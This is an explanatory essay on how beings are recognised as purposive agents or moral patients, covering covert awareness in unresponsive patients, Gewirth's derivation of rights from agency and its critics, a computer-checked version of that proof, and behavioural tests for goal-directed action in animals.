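# Recognising other beings as purposive agents or moral patients

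## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In ethics, recognising another being means judging that it has purposes or interests of its own, and that these limit what others may do to it. This judgment is usually so easy that people don't notice making it. It becomes difficult with infants, animals and people with severe brain damage, and a mistake can lead to the other being's death. Philosophers distinguish two kinds of standing that a being may have. An agent is a being that voluntarily pursues purposes it has chosen and treats as reasons for acting. A moral patient is a being to which others can owe something for its own sake, whether or not it has duties itself.

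In October 2024 Tabitha Williams had to make such a judgment about her husband, Aaron, who was thirty. A cardiac arrest had starved his brain of oxygen, and he did not respond to sound. Eleven days after his collapse, a palliative care doctor asked her to set a limit beyond which she would not press for aggressive treatment. She was to consider what Aaron would have wanted or, if she did not know, what she believed he would have wanted, and failing that, what would be best for him. Later, as she remembers it, another doctor told her that he was a vegetable and always would be. Antena 3's *„Soțul tău e acum o legumă”* ("Your husband is now a vegetable") retells the story from a New York Times feature. The first two questions concern Aaron as an agent, whose choices bind other people even when he cannot voice them, while the third concerns him as a moral patient and would make sense even if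 he had never chosen anything.

Nobody at the bedside could be sure whether Aaron still wanted or felt anything. In 1994 a task force of several medical societies declared patients in a persistent vegetative state "unaware and insensate", as the palliative care specialist Alice Hawkins recalls in *Can she hear me?* (2026). *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt that this is true of all such patients. The researchers studied 353 adults with disorders of consciousness at six centres. They asked patients to do tasks such as imagining a game of tennis or imagining opening and closing a hand, and looked for a matching response with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, or EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Of the 241 patients who showed no response to commands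 at the bedside, 60, or one in four, responded on at least one of the tests. Bodien and colleagues call this condition cognitive motor dissociation. An international panel of experts chose a plainer term for the title of *Consensus on covert awareness* (2025).

The tests can err in both directions. Among the 112 patients who visibly responded to commands, only 43 also responded on MRI or EEG, so a negative result is weak evidence that a patient is unaware. The preprint *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* (Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt ten published EEG methods for finding hidden responses to commands and ran them on recordings of people who had received no command. Three methods classed between 14 and 23 percent of these people as responding, while the other seven stayed below 7 percent. The preprint used different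 recordings from Bodien's, so it does not overturn the one-in-four figure, but some of the EEG responders in any such count may be false positives.

### Agents and moral patients

A woman who imagines playing tennis because a voice asked her to, and keeps it up for minutes, is acting on purpose, so a true positive on these tests is evidence of agency. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026) describes a further step, in which unresponsive patients in intensive care controlled a computer's tone through standard EEG. A person who cannot follow any instruction might still feel pain, and Hawkins argues that doctors should strongly consider pain relief for all patients with disorders of consciousness, including those who fail the tests. Doctors don't have to establish that a patient has purposes before giving her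 morphine, because the possibility that she is in pain is reason enough.

The fullest attempt to build a morality on agency alone comes from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, he held that action is voluntary, because the agent controls her behaviour by her own unforced and informed choice, and purposive, because she aims at something she considers worth achieving. "Worth achieving" implies no moral approval, so a burglar is as much an agent as a nurse. Gewirth wrote of prospective purposive agents to include people who are not currently acting but have the capacity and disposition to act, such as someone asleep. He argued that every agent must claim rights to freedom and well-being and must grant them to all other agents. Freedom means control of one's behaviour by unforced choice, and well-being means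 the conditions and abilities that anyone needs to act successfully, from food and health to education.

The phrase "moral agent" is narrower, because a moral agent can understand duties and be held responsible for breaking them. A small child who drags a chair to the cupboard to get at the biscuits has a purpose and a plan, but nobody would hold her morally responsible for theft.

"Moral patient" is the widest of these terms. A moral patient is a being with moral status, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines as mattering morally, to some degree, for its own sake. The term usually covers all agents and many beings that are not agents. According to the Wikipedia article *Moral patienthood*, however, Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights* kept it for beings that deserve direct moral concern and are not moral agents. The wide sense is more convenient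 because a person can both make choices and be hurt.

### Having rights and being owed protection

A moral patient is a being that can itself be wronged. Rules can also protect things that are not moral patients. A ban on slashing paintings, for example, protects them for the sake of their owners and the public. Kant similarly held that people should avoid cruelty to animals because the habit might lead them to mistreat humans. This reasoning protects dogs, but on Kant's view a man who kicks a dog does not wrong the dog itself. Anyone who thinks he does wrong the dog is treating it as a moral patient.

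Some philosophers think that beings that others can wrong have different degrees of moral status, and they call the highest degree full moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others may not kill a being with this status even to save several more like it. Only rare circumstances can override the prohibition, and even then there is reason to regret what happened. On one version of the view, people may do whatever produces the most good overall with a being of lower status, as long as they count the being's own good. Many people think about laboratory mice this way but would be appalled to hear the same reasoning applied to a toddler.

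Whether a moral patient that is not an agent can hold rights depends on what a right is. According to the will theory, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended, a right gives its holder control over another person's duty, so that she can insist on it or release the other person from it. Beings that cannot make such choices, including infants and probably all animals, would then have no rights, however much others owe them. According to the interest theory, of which Joseph Raz gave a well-known version, a being has a right when one of its interests is important enough to put others under a duty. A baby's interest in being fed would qualify, and a goldfish's interest in clean water might. Will theorists struggle to explain rights that the holder cannot give up, such as the right not to be a slave. Interest theorists have to explain why a shopkeeper who would profit from my keeping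 a promise to you has no right that I keep it.

### Detection, acceptance and compliance

Recognition has three stages, and a person can get through one and fail at the next. Detection is seeing that a being has purposes. Acceptance is granting that having purposes gives the being claims. Compliance is acting on those claims.

Patients whose remaining abilities show up only on a scan are examples of failed detection. Their doctors may have had sound views about human rights but were wrong about what the patients could still do. Bodien and colleagues point out that missing these abilities could affect the decision to withdraw life-sustaining treatment.

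The conduct of American slaveholders shows that detection can occur without acceptance. They gave the people they owned complicated instructions, supported laws against teaching them to read, and hunted those who escaped. These actions make sense only if the people they enslaved could understand ends and make plans. András Kornai (2014) remarks in *Bounding the impact of AGI* that declaring one's opponents subhuman has historically been the easiest way to deny their rights.

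Someone can also accept a claim and then ignore it. Kornai cites the familiar phrase "I know I shouldn't, but" and observes that agents live and function with this kind of self-contradiction all the time. For example, a doctor may believe that an unresponsive woman can hear, and agree that she is entitled not to have her chances of survival discussed over her bed, but still discuss them there because the ward round is running late.

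The three failures need different remedies. A brain scanner would not have helped the slaves, because nobody doubted that they had purposes, and a better moral theory does not help a patient whom nobody suspects of listening. Neither would help the doctor who is running late; he needs a rule, or a colleague who will stop him.

### The criteria on offer

What detection should look for depends on what gives a being its claims in the first place. The main proposals are these:

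- Agency. Kant based the dignity of rational beings on their capacity to set ends by practical reasoning, and Gewirth based rights on purposive action.
- Sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. Peter Singer, the best-known defender of this approach, holds that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whichever species they occur in.
- Being the subject of a life. This is Regan's criterion, and it asks for more than sentience: beliefs and desires, memory, some sense of a future, and a life that can go well or badly for the one who lives it.
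- Membership of a kind. A human being who cannot reason has full moral status, on this view, because she belongs to a species whose members typically can.
- Relationships. Eva Kittay argues that being someone's child is sufficient for full moral status, while other philosophers appeal to membership of a shared community.

Most people believe that infants and humans with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status and that most animals do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no existing account has fully justified that combination. Requiring agency would exclude infants, while treating sentience as sufficient would give most animals the same status as humans. Basing status on species membership gives the answer most people want, but it is hard to see why an individual should gain status from abilities that only other members of its species have. Relationships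 give reasons only to those who stand in them, so a visiting Martian with no tie to any human would have no reason of this sort to spare a human baby.

### Six cases

The criteria agree about many beings and come apart over others, and six cases are enough to show where.

An adult stranger is the easy case, since she meets every criterion except a close relationship. A three-year-old pursues what she wants, including things she can't have until tomorrow, yet adults overrule her many times a day. This need not lower her status, since most philosophers who speak of full moral status think it is compatible with some paternalism towards children.

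An adult with a profound intellectual disability may have less capacity for planning than the three-year-old and no prospect of acquiring more, so an argument from the child's potential does not apply to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* traces the difficulty mainly to accounts that base moral status on an individual's own attributes. Some philosophers respond by choosing attributes that more humans share. Others grant full status on secondary grounds, by "courtesy" or "proxy". Still others stop basing moral status on individual attributes.

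The unresponsive patient may have all the capacities of the stranger or almost none, so the uncertainty is about the facts. Much of the chimpanzee's behaviour is in plain view, but people disagree about what follows from it. Kornai counts making tools for later use, which researchers have seen chimpanzees do, as purposive action. He also mentions the goldfish, which many people wrongly believe has a memory of three seconds. As long as people believe this, he writes, they will take goldfish for automata whose freedom and well-being have no value.

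A rough first sorting of the six looks like this:

| Case | Agency | Sentience | Subject of a life | Member of a rational kind | Relationships with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult stranger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Three-year-old | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Adult with a profound intellectual disability | Little or none | Yes | Probably | Yes | Often strong |
| Unresponsive patient | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Often strong |
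| Chimpanzee | In part, or disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Rare |
| Goldfish | Disputed | Disputed | Doubtful | No | Weak |

In all six cases, humans do the judging. Kornai asked instead whether machines would recognise humans as agents. He asked this because he hoped to restrain artificial general intelligence (machines that act and reason for themselves at least as well as humans do) with a formal proof that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. Such a proof would protect humans only if the machine recognised them as agents, and he saw no guarantee that it would, given how often humans disregard one another's claims.

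## How rights to freedom and well-being are derived from agency

The proof that Kornai hoped would restrain machines goes back to Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978). At the time, many philosophers doubted that anyone could prove a moral judgment. Emotivists held that "theft is wrong" expresses the speaker's attitude and is neither true nor false, and relativists held that such judgments are valid only within a culture. Gewirth wanted a moral principle that would bind every rational agent, including one who does not care about other people.

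Under Hume's Law, no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from facts alone. The fact that agents need food, for example, does not entail that anyone ought to let them keep it. To address this problem, Gewirth used what he called the dialectically necessary method. He took up the agent's own point of view and asked which judgments she has to make because she is acting, and what those judgments commit her to, rather than arguing that she has rights because she is an agent. The first value in the argument comes from the agent herself, because she wants something.

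A judgment is dialectically necessary for an agent if she cannot deny it without implying that she is not an agent. Similarly, someone could be silent, but she cannot truthfully say aloud "I am not speaking". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, strictly, Gewirth's conclusion is that every rational agent must hold that all agents have rights, which is weaker than the claim that all agents have them. Gewirth thought the difference had no practical importance, because what a rational agent ought to do is what she logically has to accept that she ought to do.

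### The argument, with a burglar as the agent

Deryck Beyleveld, in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights* (2011), explains the argument using a representative agent called Albert and a second agent called Brenda. Suppose Albert is an unscrupulous burglar breaking into a house Brenda owns. Albert makes seven judgments in the course of the argument.

1. **"I do X voluntarily for purpose E."** Albert forces the kitchen window in order to steal Brenda's jewellery. Nobody is making him do it. The argument needs no theory of free will, since Beyleveld counts behaviour as voluntary if the agent feels himself to be its cause, even if determinism is true.

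2. **"E is good."** This follows from the concept of acting for a purpose. "Good" means only that Albert values the jewellery enough to go after it. He might even believe that stealing is wrong.

3. **"My freedom and well-being are necessary goods."** The move rests on the principle of instrumental reason, which requires anyone with a purpose either to pursue what is necessary for it or to give the purpose up. Albert could give up jewellery for cash, or burglary for fishing, but whatever he wanted he would still need to be alive, in reasonable health and in control of his own movements.

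4. **"Other people ought not to take these goods from me."** Brenda could lock Albert in the cellar, and he could then pursue very little. He has judged that he must have his freedom, so according to Gewirth he cannot find it acceptable for her to remove it.

5. **"I have rights to freedom and well-being."** A claim right is a right that puts other people under a duty. To hold that others ought to leave these goods alone is therefore to claim a right to them. Gewirth called this claim prudential, because it protects Albert's own interest in acting successfully and does not yet grant Brenda anything. It does not cover the jewellery, which he could do without.

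6. **"I have these rights because I am an agent."** Suppose Albert says that he has them because he is strong. He then implies that he would lose them if he became weak. But a weak Albert would still be an agent and would still have to claim them, by the steps above. The same reply disposes of any other feature that he could lose while remaining an agent, so being an agent must be enough. Gewirth called this the Argument from the Sufficiency of Agency.

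7. **"Every prospective purposive agent has a claim right to freedom and well-being."** If being an agent is enough in Albert's case, it is enough in Brenda's. This is a matter of logic, and the claim is now a moral one because it protects her interests as well as his.

The Principle of Generic Consistency restates the last judgment as an instruction to act in accord with the generic rights of one's recipients as well as one's own. Recipients are the people an action affects, including Brenda in this case. Gewirth did not predict that Albert would follow the principle, but if Albert climbs through the window anyway, he acts against a judgment he is committed to making.

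Beyleveld adds a condition at the third step. An agent need not want to remain an agent, so Albert has to defend his freedom and well-being only to the extent that he is unwilling to have his capacity to act damaged. A man who takes up a dangerous sport or decides to die does not contradict himself as long as he understands what he is giving up. Beyleveld therefore interprets the generic rights in line with the will theory, under which Albert can release Brenda from her duties towards him. He rejects Gewirth's view that agents also have duties to themselves.

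### What freedom and well-being include

Violence, coercion and deception can all take away an agent's freedom. So can an addiction or a compulsion, because someone in the grip of either no longer controls what she does. Gewirth divided well-being into three levels:

- **Basic well-being** is what anyone needs in order to act at all: life, health, physical integrity and enough mental balance to pursue an aim, along with the food, clothing and shelter that keep a person alive.
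- **Nonsubtractive well-being** is what an agent needs to keep her ability to act undiminished. She loses some of it when someone robs her, breaks a promise to her, slanders her or makes her work in unsafe conditions.
- **Additive well-being** is what she needs to extend her abilities. Education, income, self-esteem and virtues such as courage and prudence belong here.

Albert's burglary damages Brenda's nonsubtractive well-being. If he also took the insulin from her fridge, he would threaten her basic well-being. Gewirth considers this worse because he ranks basic goods above nonsubtractive ones, and nonsubtractive goods above additive ones. He called this ranking the criterion of degrees of necessity for action, and it comes from the same instrumental reasoning as the third step. An agent needs her life to use her savings, so she has to rank her life higher. The ranking also settles conflicts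 between people, so a starving man's claim to a loaf would outweigh the baker's claim to keep it.

The list is deliberately abstract. Human agents need air of a certain composition, but agents with different bodies might not. Even among humans, a food such as peanuts can nourish one person and kill another. In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, Beyleveld argues that the principle remains universal despite such differences, because each agent has a right to whatever plays the necessary role in that agent's life.

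The rights to freedom and well-being include a right to help. If Albert falls from the roof and breaks his leg, he cannot protect his basic well-being by his own efforts, and leaving him alone would not restore it. He therefore has to hold that Brenda ought to call an ambulance and, once he reaches the seventh step of the argument, that he ought to do the same for her. The duty does not apply when helping would require the helper to sacrifice something comparable.

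### From needing something to having a right to it

Most critics accept that an agent would be irrational to disregard the conditions of her own agency. Their objections begin at the fourth step, where Albert moves from judging what he needs to judging what Brenda ought to do.

Alasdair MacIntyre, who compared belief in human rights to belief in witches and unicorns, argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something is different from having a right to it. If I have a right to something, others ought not to interfere with my having it, but this does not follow from my needing it. He also thought that rights depend on social institutions. *Natural Rights and Human Vulnerability* (2002) explains that he rejected rights that belong to human beings as such but accepted legal rights that courts enforce. In a passage in Church Life Journal's *The Fractured Metaphysics of Protests*, he says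 that until near the close of the Middle Ages, no ancient or medieval language had an expression that "a right" correctly translates. If Romans had purposes and needed their health but had no concept of a right to it, claiming such a right can hardly be part of what it is to act.

The historical objection is the weaker half of MacIntyre's case. Gewirth needs the Roman to accept only that other people ought not to maim him or lock him up, and the Roman could think that without having a word for "a right". Beyleveld also separates the existence of a right from its recognition. Saying that a right exists means that people ought to recognise the corresponding duties, which can be true even where no court or custom does so. But this still leaves unexplained how a need produces the "ought".

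Beyleveld reports Kai Nielsen's objection that Gewirth confuses a "must" that states a requirement with an "ought" that tells people what to do. A fire must have oxygen to burn, but depriving it of oxygen does not wrong it. Gewirth answers that Albert speaks as an agent trying to get something done, not as an observer describing himself, so when he says "I must have my freedom" he opposes anyone who would take it. Beyleveld builds on this with what he calls the Argument from Attitudinal Consistency. Albert has to oppose interference against his will, and of all the positions he could take on interference, only the claim that he has a right requires this opposition.

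However, opposing interference is not obviously the same as claiming a right against it. A goalkeeper opposes every shot without thinking that the striker ought not to shoot. Gewirth could reply that the goalkeeper can stop wanting to win, whereas no agent can stop needing freedom and well-being. That explains why Albert's opposition must be permanent and strong, but not why it must include a judgment about Brenda's duties. He might try to escape while refusing to say either that she may lock him up or that she may not. Gewirth treats refusing to claim a right to freedom and well-being as accepting being without them, but an amoral burglar has no evident reason to agree.

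Beyleveld's 2011 article contains a newer argument for the same move. Suppose Albert were completely impartial and treated Brenda's need for freedom and well-being as though it were his own. He would have to conclude that he ought to protect her freedom and well-being unless she did not want him to, which is the same as granting her a right. Impartiality only makes Albert extend to Brenda the attitude he already has towards himself, so that attitude must already contain the claim to a right, whether or not he is impartial. Beyleveld thinks this "surely constitutes a refutation of all scepticism" about the move.

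A sceptic can still ask who has the duty. Albert originally judges that he ought to protect the conditions of his own agency. When he extends this judgment to Brenda, it becomes the judgment that Albert ought to protect the conditions of hers, which does give her a claim against him. But the original judgment concerned only Albert's conduct towards himself and made no demand on anyone else. Beyleveld's argument shows that an impartial person would need to add little to arrive at rights, but it is less convincing as a proof that a partial person has already arrived at them.

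### From one agent's rights to everyone's

If Albert has to claim rights for himself, then by the same reasoning Brenda has to claim them for herself. But it does not follow that either has to accept the other's claim, as Gewirth's argument requires. Similarly, opposing goalkeepers must each want to keep the ball out of their own net, but neither has to want the other to succeed.

Bernard Williams gave the best-known version of this objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. Albert claims rights because he needs certain goods for his purposes, and he doesn't need Brenda to have them. Williams put the problem as a dilemma, which *Williams' False Dilemma* (Beyleveld, 2013) sets out. A requirement that binds real agents whatever they want has to start from their own purposes, but then it does not extend to other people. If the requirement is instead impartial from the start, as Kant's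 is, it does not apply to real agents with lives of their own.

Beyleveld accepts that no one can derive Brenda's right from Albert's need, but he denies that Gewirth tries to. On his reading, Albert's need determines which goods he claims, but Albert is committed to claiming them because he would otherwise misunderstand what it is to be an agent. This commitment does not vary with his tastes or circumstances, so the reason for it must be something he shares with every other agent. Beyleveld thinks that most critics overlook the Argument from the Sufficiency of Agency, in which Albert finds that his rights cannot be grounded in any feature special to him.

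That argument works well against features such as strength, sex or nationality, all of which Albert could lose while remaining an agent. But he could also say that he has rights because he is this particular agent, the one whose purposes are his own. He cannot lose that feature, so we learn nothing by asking what would happen if he did. Beyleveld attributes this kind of objection to J. Scheuermann and replies that Albert cannot be the particular agent he is without having the capacities that make anyone an agent. That is true, but Albert can accept it and still insist that his reason includes what is particular to him. Similarly, a mother could not be her daughter's mother without being a mother, but her reason for staying up with the child is that this girl is her own.

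Andrew Chitty also objected that if Albert's claim gives his will authority over his own freedom, generalising the claim might give his will authority over Brenda's freedom too. Others would then have to protect her freedom only as far as Albert wished. Beyleveld answers that Albert has authority over his own freedom because he is an agent, so if Brenda is also an agent, she has the same authority over hers. This answer succeeds if being an agent is Albert's whole reason for claiming that authority, which is also the point in dispute with Scheuermann.

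Christine Korsgaard, who also follows Kant, thinks Gewirth's argument fails because he treats reasons for action as essentially private. She draws on Wittgenstein's work on language to argue that reasons are public from the beginning. If that is right, Albert cannot treat his own need as a reason while regarding Brenda's as no reason for him. Beyleveld denies in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation* that Gewirth assumes reasons are essentially private, and he calls Korsgaard's appeal to Wittgenstein unnecessary.

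In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch raises an objection that would apply even to a flawless derivation. He asks why anyone should obey a principle merely because accepting it is part of being an agent. Someone might be content to be a "shmagent", a being that resembles an agent but lacks that commitment. Beyleveld replies that Albert would remain an agent if he rejected the principle; he would only have failed to understand what he is. Anyone who asks why he should care is already looking for a reason to act, so he cannot coherently speak as though he were not an agent. This reply makes the question seem confused, but it gives Albert no new motive, since a burglar can contradict himself and carry on.

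### The computer-checked version

Computers are well suited to resolving disputes about whether each step follows. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller published a formal version of the argument in October 2018, in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, and added a stronger one in April 2019. They used the proof assistant Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated premises by fixed rules. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) reports that the whole proof takes less than a second to check on an ordinary laptop.

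Their basic language is higher-order logic, which can make general statements about properties and propositions as well as individuals. In it they reconstructed a logic of obligation by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, which handles duties that depend on circumstances, including those that arise when someone has already broken another duty. For example, Albert ought not to break the window, but if he does, he ought to pay for it. Simpler logics of obligation produce paradoxes in such cases.

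Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also had to represent the agent's point of view, because much of the argument depends on the word "I". They used the philosopher David Kaplan's logic of words whose reference changes with the speaker. In Kaplan's system, a sentence is valid if it is true in every context in which someone could use it. For example, "I exist" is valid because it is true whenever anyone says it, even though the speaker might never have been born. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used this kind of validity to represent Gewirth's dialectical necessity.

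The argument did not go through with Gewirth's stated premises alone. In ordinary words, the premises of the formal version are these:

| Premise | Origin |
|---|---|
| If someone acts on a purpose, that purpose is good for her. | Gewirth |
| If a purpose is good for someone, so is whatever she needs for it. | Gewirth |
| Every purpose requires freedom and well-being. | Gewirth |
| Having freedom and well-being is possible but not guaranteed. | Made explicit so that the logic can treat them as obligatory |
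| Anyone who is an agent from one point of view is an agent from every point of view. | Added |
| If something is possible and is good for someone almost by definition, it ought to be the case. | Added |
| If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible. | Added, as a variant of Kant's "ought implies can" |
| Someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if it cannot come about. | Added |

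The proof then follows Gewirth's argument. Albert has a purpose, so his freedom and well-being are good for him whatever that purpose is. Therefore he ought to have them, it ought to be possible for him to have them, and nobody ought to interfere with them. In symbols, individual *a* has a right to property φ if and only if O(∀*b* ¬InterferesWith(*b*, φ(*a*))), where O means "it ought to be the case that" and *b* ranges over individuals. This right covers only non-interference, so the formal proof does not establish the duty to call an ambulance for Albert.

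The comments in the proof's source file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, distinguish a weak conclusion from a strong one. The weak conclusion is that "I have a claim right to my freedom and well-being" is true from each agent's point of view. The strong conclusion is that, from each agent's point of view, every agent has such a right. Williams and other critics deny that the strong conclusion follows from the weak one. The formal version proves the strong conclusion directly, rather than from the weak one, by running the same steps for any individual from any point of view. It then derives the weak conclusion from the strong one.

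It can do this because of the added premise that what is good for someone ought, almost by definition, to be the case. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller intend this premise to capture the idea of seeking the good, and describe it as the weakest implicit premise they could find. But it holds for every individual from every point of view. Brenda's freedom is by definition good for her, so it follows from Albert's point of view too that she ought to have it. The formula does not distinguish an "ought" that guides only the person with the purpose from one that binds everybody else. Anyone who finds Williams's objection persuasive will reject this premise, and the computer cannot show that they are wrong to do so.

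A more ordinary reason to doubt the premise about interference is that, read literally, it implies that if a landslide makes it impossible for a trapped hiker to survive, some individual must be interfering with her. The premise is an equivalence, and the proof uses it to turn "it ought to be possible for Albert to have his freedom" into "nobody ought to interfere with it", so the proof cannot simply drop the half that has this implication.

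The computer-checked proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises. A separate program, Nitpick, also showed that the premises are consistent by finding a model, with one individual and two possible worlds, in which all of them hold. Consistency matters because any conclusion follows from inconsistent premises, but the model is no evidence that the premises are true. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller chose the argument to demonstrate a method for representing complicated ethical theories, and they say that they do not aim to defend it. *Safety without alignment* (2023) relies on the argument more heavily, as part of a plan for giving machines a morality.

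One added premise also bypasses the problem of recognition. Under this premise, if Brenda is an agent from her own point of view, she is also an agent from Albert's. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller remark that this gives agents a kind of ability to recognise one another. But a real burglar has no access to Brenda's point of view and has to go by what he can see and hear.

### Starting from human rights instead

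Beyleveld believes Gewirth's whole proof is sound, but he knows few philosophers agree. In 2011 he offered a substitute argument for those who accept human rights. It keeps the first three of Albert's judgments, which are the least controversial, and takes equality from Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights: "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights."

The argument depends on the assumption that anyone who accepts this is committed to impartiality, and so must give Brenda's need for the conditions of agency the same weight as his own. He already holds that he ought to protect those conditions for himself, unless he is willing to lose them. He must therefore hold that he ought to protect them for her, unless she is willing to lose them, which amounts to granting her the generic rights.

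The Declaration does not mention "conditions of agency", so Beyleveld connects them to the rights it does contain. It would be insincere to grant someone a right to do something but deny her a right to the means of doing it. A person cannot use a right to speak or vote if she is starving or locked up. A declaration that grants any rights to act therefore implicitly grants rights to the freedom and well-being that anyone needs to use them. Beyleveld concludes that judges and legislators who apply human rights law have to interpret it in line with the Principle of Generic Consistency, or else deny either that human beings are equal in dignity and rights or that they themselves are agents.

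Beyleveld illustrates the consequences with the case of Dianne Pretty, who was dying of motor neurone disease and wanted her husband to be able to help her die without committing a crime. In 2002 the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life does not include a right to die. Beyleveld agrees, because agents do not need death in order to act. The Court allowed the United Kingdom to keep its ban on assisting suicide, but held that the ban affected her right to respect for private life, which protects a person's choices about how to live. That finding fits his view that agents control their own rights. But he thinks the Court was wrong to treat the prohibition of inhuman and degrading treatment as purely negative in her case, since the generic rights also require help for someone who faces suffocation and cannot prevent it herself.

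Beyleveld's substitute persuades readers who reject Gewirth's later steps, but it binds only agents who already accept that human beings are equal, whereas Gewirth's argument was meant to bind an agent whatever he believed. Beyleveld concedes this and looks at other ways to support equality, none of which satisfies him. Some people call equality self-evident, but others deny it. David Gauthier argued that treating others as equals is generally in our own interest, and Beyleveld answers that "generally" leaves exceptions. Neil MacCormick suggested asking why anyone should *not* take equal account of other people's interests. Beyleveld replies that an agent necessarily values his own purposes but not necessarily anybody else's, so the agent can reasonably ask for a reason to take equal account of them.

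The Declaration also refers to human beings, while Gewirth's principle concerns agents. Under Article 1, all human beings are endowed with reason and conscience. This is false of newborn babies, and Beyleveld suggests reading it as a statement about the capacities of the species. Brenda and Albert qualify on either reading. If Albert complains after his arrest that the police have violated his human rights, and means rights that he holds simply as a human being, he has accepted Beyleveld's premise and therefore Brenda's claim against him. If he says that he never believed in human equality and only wants to be let go, Beyleveld's substitute argument does not commit him to accepting her claim.

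## Which behaviour shows that a being acts for purposes

Brenda has to judge from Albert's behaviour whether he has purposes. Six kinds of behaviour count as evidence. From weakest to strongest, they are moving without a push, reaching the same goal in different ways, making goal-directed choices, planning for a future need, revising a belief on new evidence, and giving reasons. Stronger evidence rules out more explanations that don't involve purposes.

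The order of these tests is only a rough guide, because a being can pass a strong test and fail a weak one. For example, a patient who can imagine playing tennis when asked may be unable to move a finger.

### Movement and varied means

Self-propelled movement shows that nothing else is pushing the object, which distinguishes a beetle crossing a yard from a leaf blowing across it. But a clockwork mouse and a sleeping man's twitching leg also move without being pushed, so such movement is only weak evidence of purpose, though it justifies further observation.

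William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. If someone puts a card over the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there. If someone builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way to her. Reaching one end by varied means rules out a fixed movement that happens to finish somewhere useful, but a homing torpedo also passes this test, because it changes course whenever its target does. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, calls such torpedoes purposeful. But the torpedo's steering does not depend on its wanting to hit anything, so a stronger test has to check whether a being's behaviour depends on what it wants.

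### Goals and habits

A rat that presses a lever for food seems to press because it wants the food. Behaviourists had another explanation, in which each pellet strengthens a link between the situation and the pressing, until the rat presses without any thought of pellets. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment that separates the two explanations. Psychologists call the method outcome devaluation, and it has three steps:

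1. **Train the action.** A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers sucrose pellets.
2. **Make the food unattractive.** In separate sessions, the rat eats the pellets and researchers inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. It soon goes off them. Control rats get the same pellets and the same injections on different days, so they still like the pellets.
3. **Bring back the lever without the food.** The researchers count how often each rat presses while the lever delivers nothing.

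The last step withholds the pellets because a rat that received them again could learn that pressing now brings something disgusting. Without them, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. If it presses less than the control rats, it was pressing for the pellets. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) calls this a goal-directed action. If it presses as much as the control rats, the pressing is a habit.

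The method also works without making animals ill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), researchers let mice fill up for 45 minutes on either the flavour they had earned by pressing or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the earned flavour than after filling up on the other. They ate similar amounts of both flavours, so a general loss of appetite does not explain the difference.

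An animal's habits do not always reflect what it wants. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had learned to dislike food pellets pressed a lever as much as control rats did while no pellets came. They pressed less than the controls only when the lever delivered pellets again.

The same animal can act out of habit at one time and for a goal at another. Bouton reports that in one common procedure, pressing can become a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. In another, rats could earn pellets only during a thirty-second tone, and half of the tones brought no pellet. Their pressing was still goal-directed after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, but it became a habit when the researchers made sure that every tone could bring a pellet. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once its result is predictable. An unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can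 make a habit goal-directed again.

A failed devaluation test is therefore evidence about only one piece of behaviour at one time. A man who drives to his old office on the first day of a new job is acting out of habit, but he still has purposes. A passed test is better evidence, since it shows that the animal acts because of a result it values, though it does not show that the animal can consider anything beyond the pellet it wants now.

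### Planning for a future need

An ape that picks up a stick beside a termite mound may only be responding to the mound. That explanation is much less likely if the ape takes the stick an hour before it can use it. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested this with bonobos and orangutans in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). They taught the apes to get grapes out of a container with a tool, then put the container behind a clear panel and let each ape choose from suitable and unsuitable tools. The ape then had to leave the room for an hour. Meanwhile, the researchers removed the panel and any tools left behind, so only an ape that had taken a suitable tool with it could get the grapes.

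According to Science News' *Mental Leap*, three bonobos and three orangutans each had 16 trials and succeeded in seven on average, though one succeeded in 15 and another in two. Mulcahy and Call then made the two best apes wait 14 hours. Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead* reports that one of them, an orangutan called Dokana, came back with the right tool in seven of 11 trials. When she brought the wrong tool, she worked out how to alter it.

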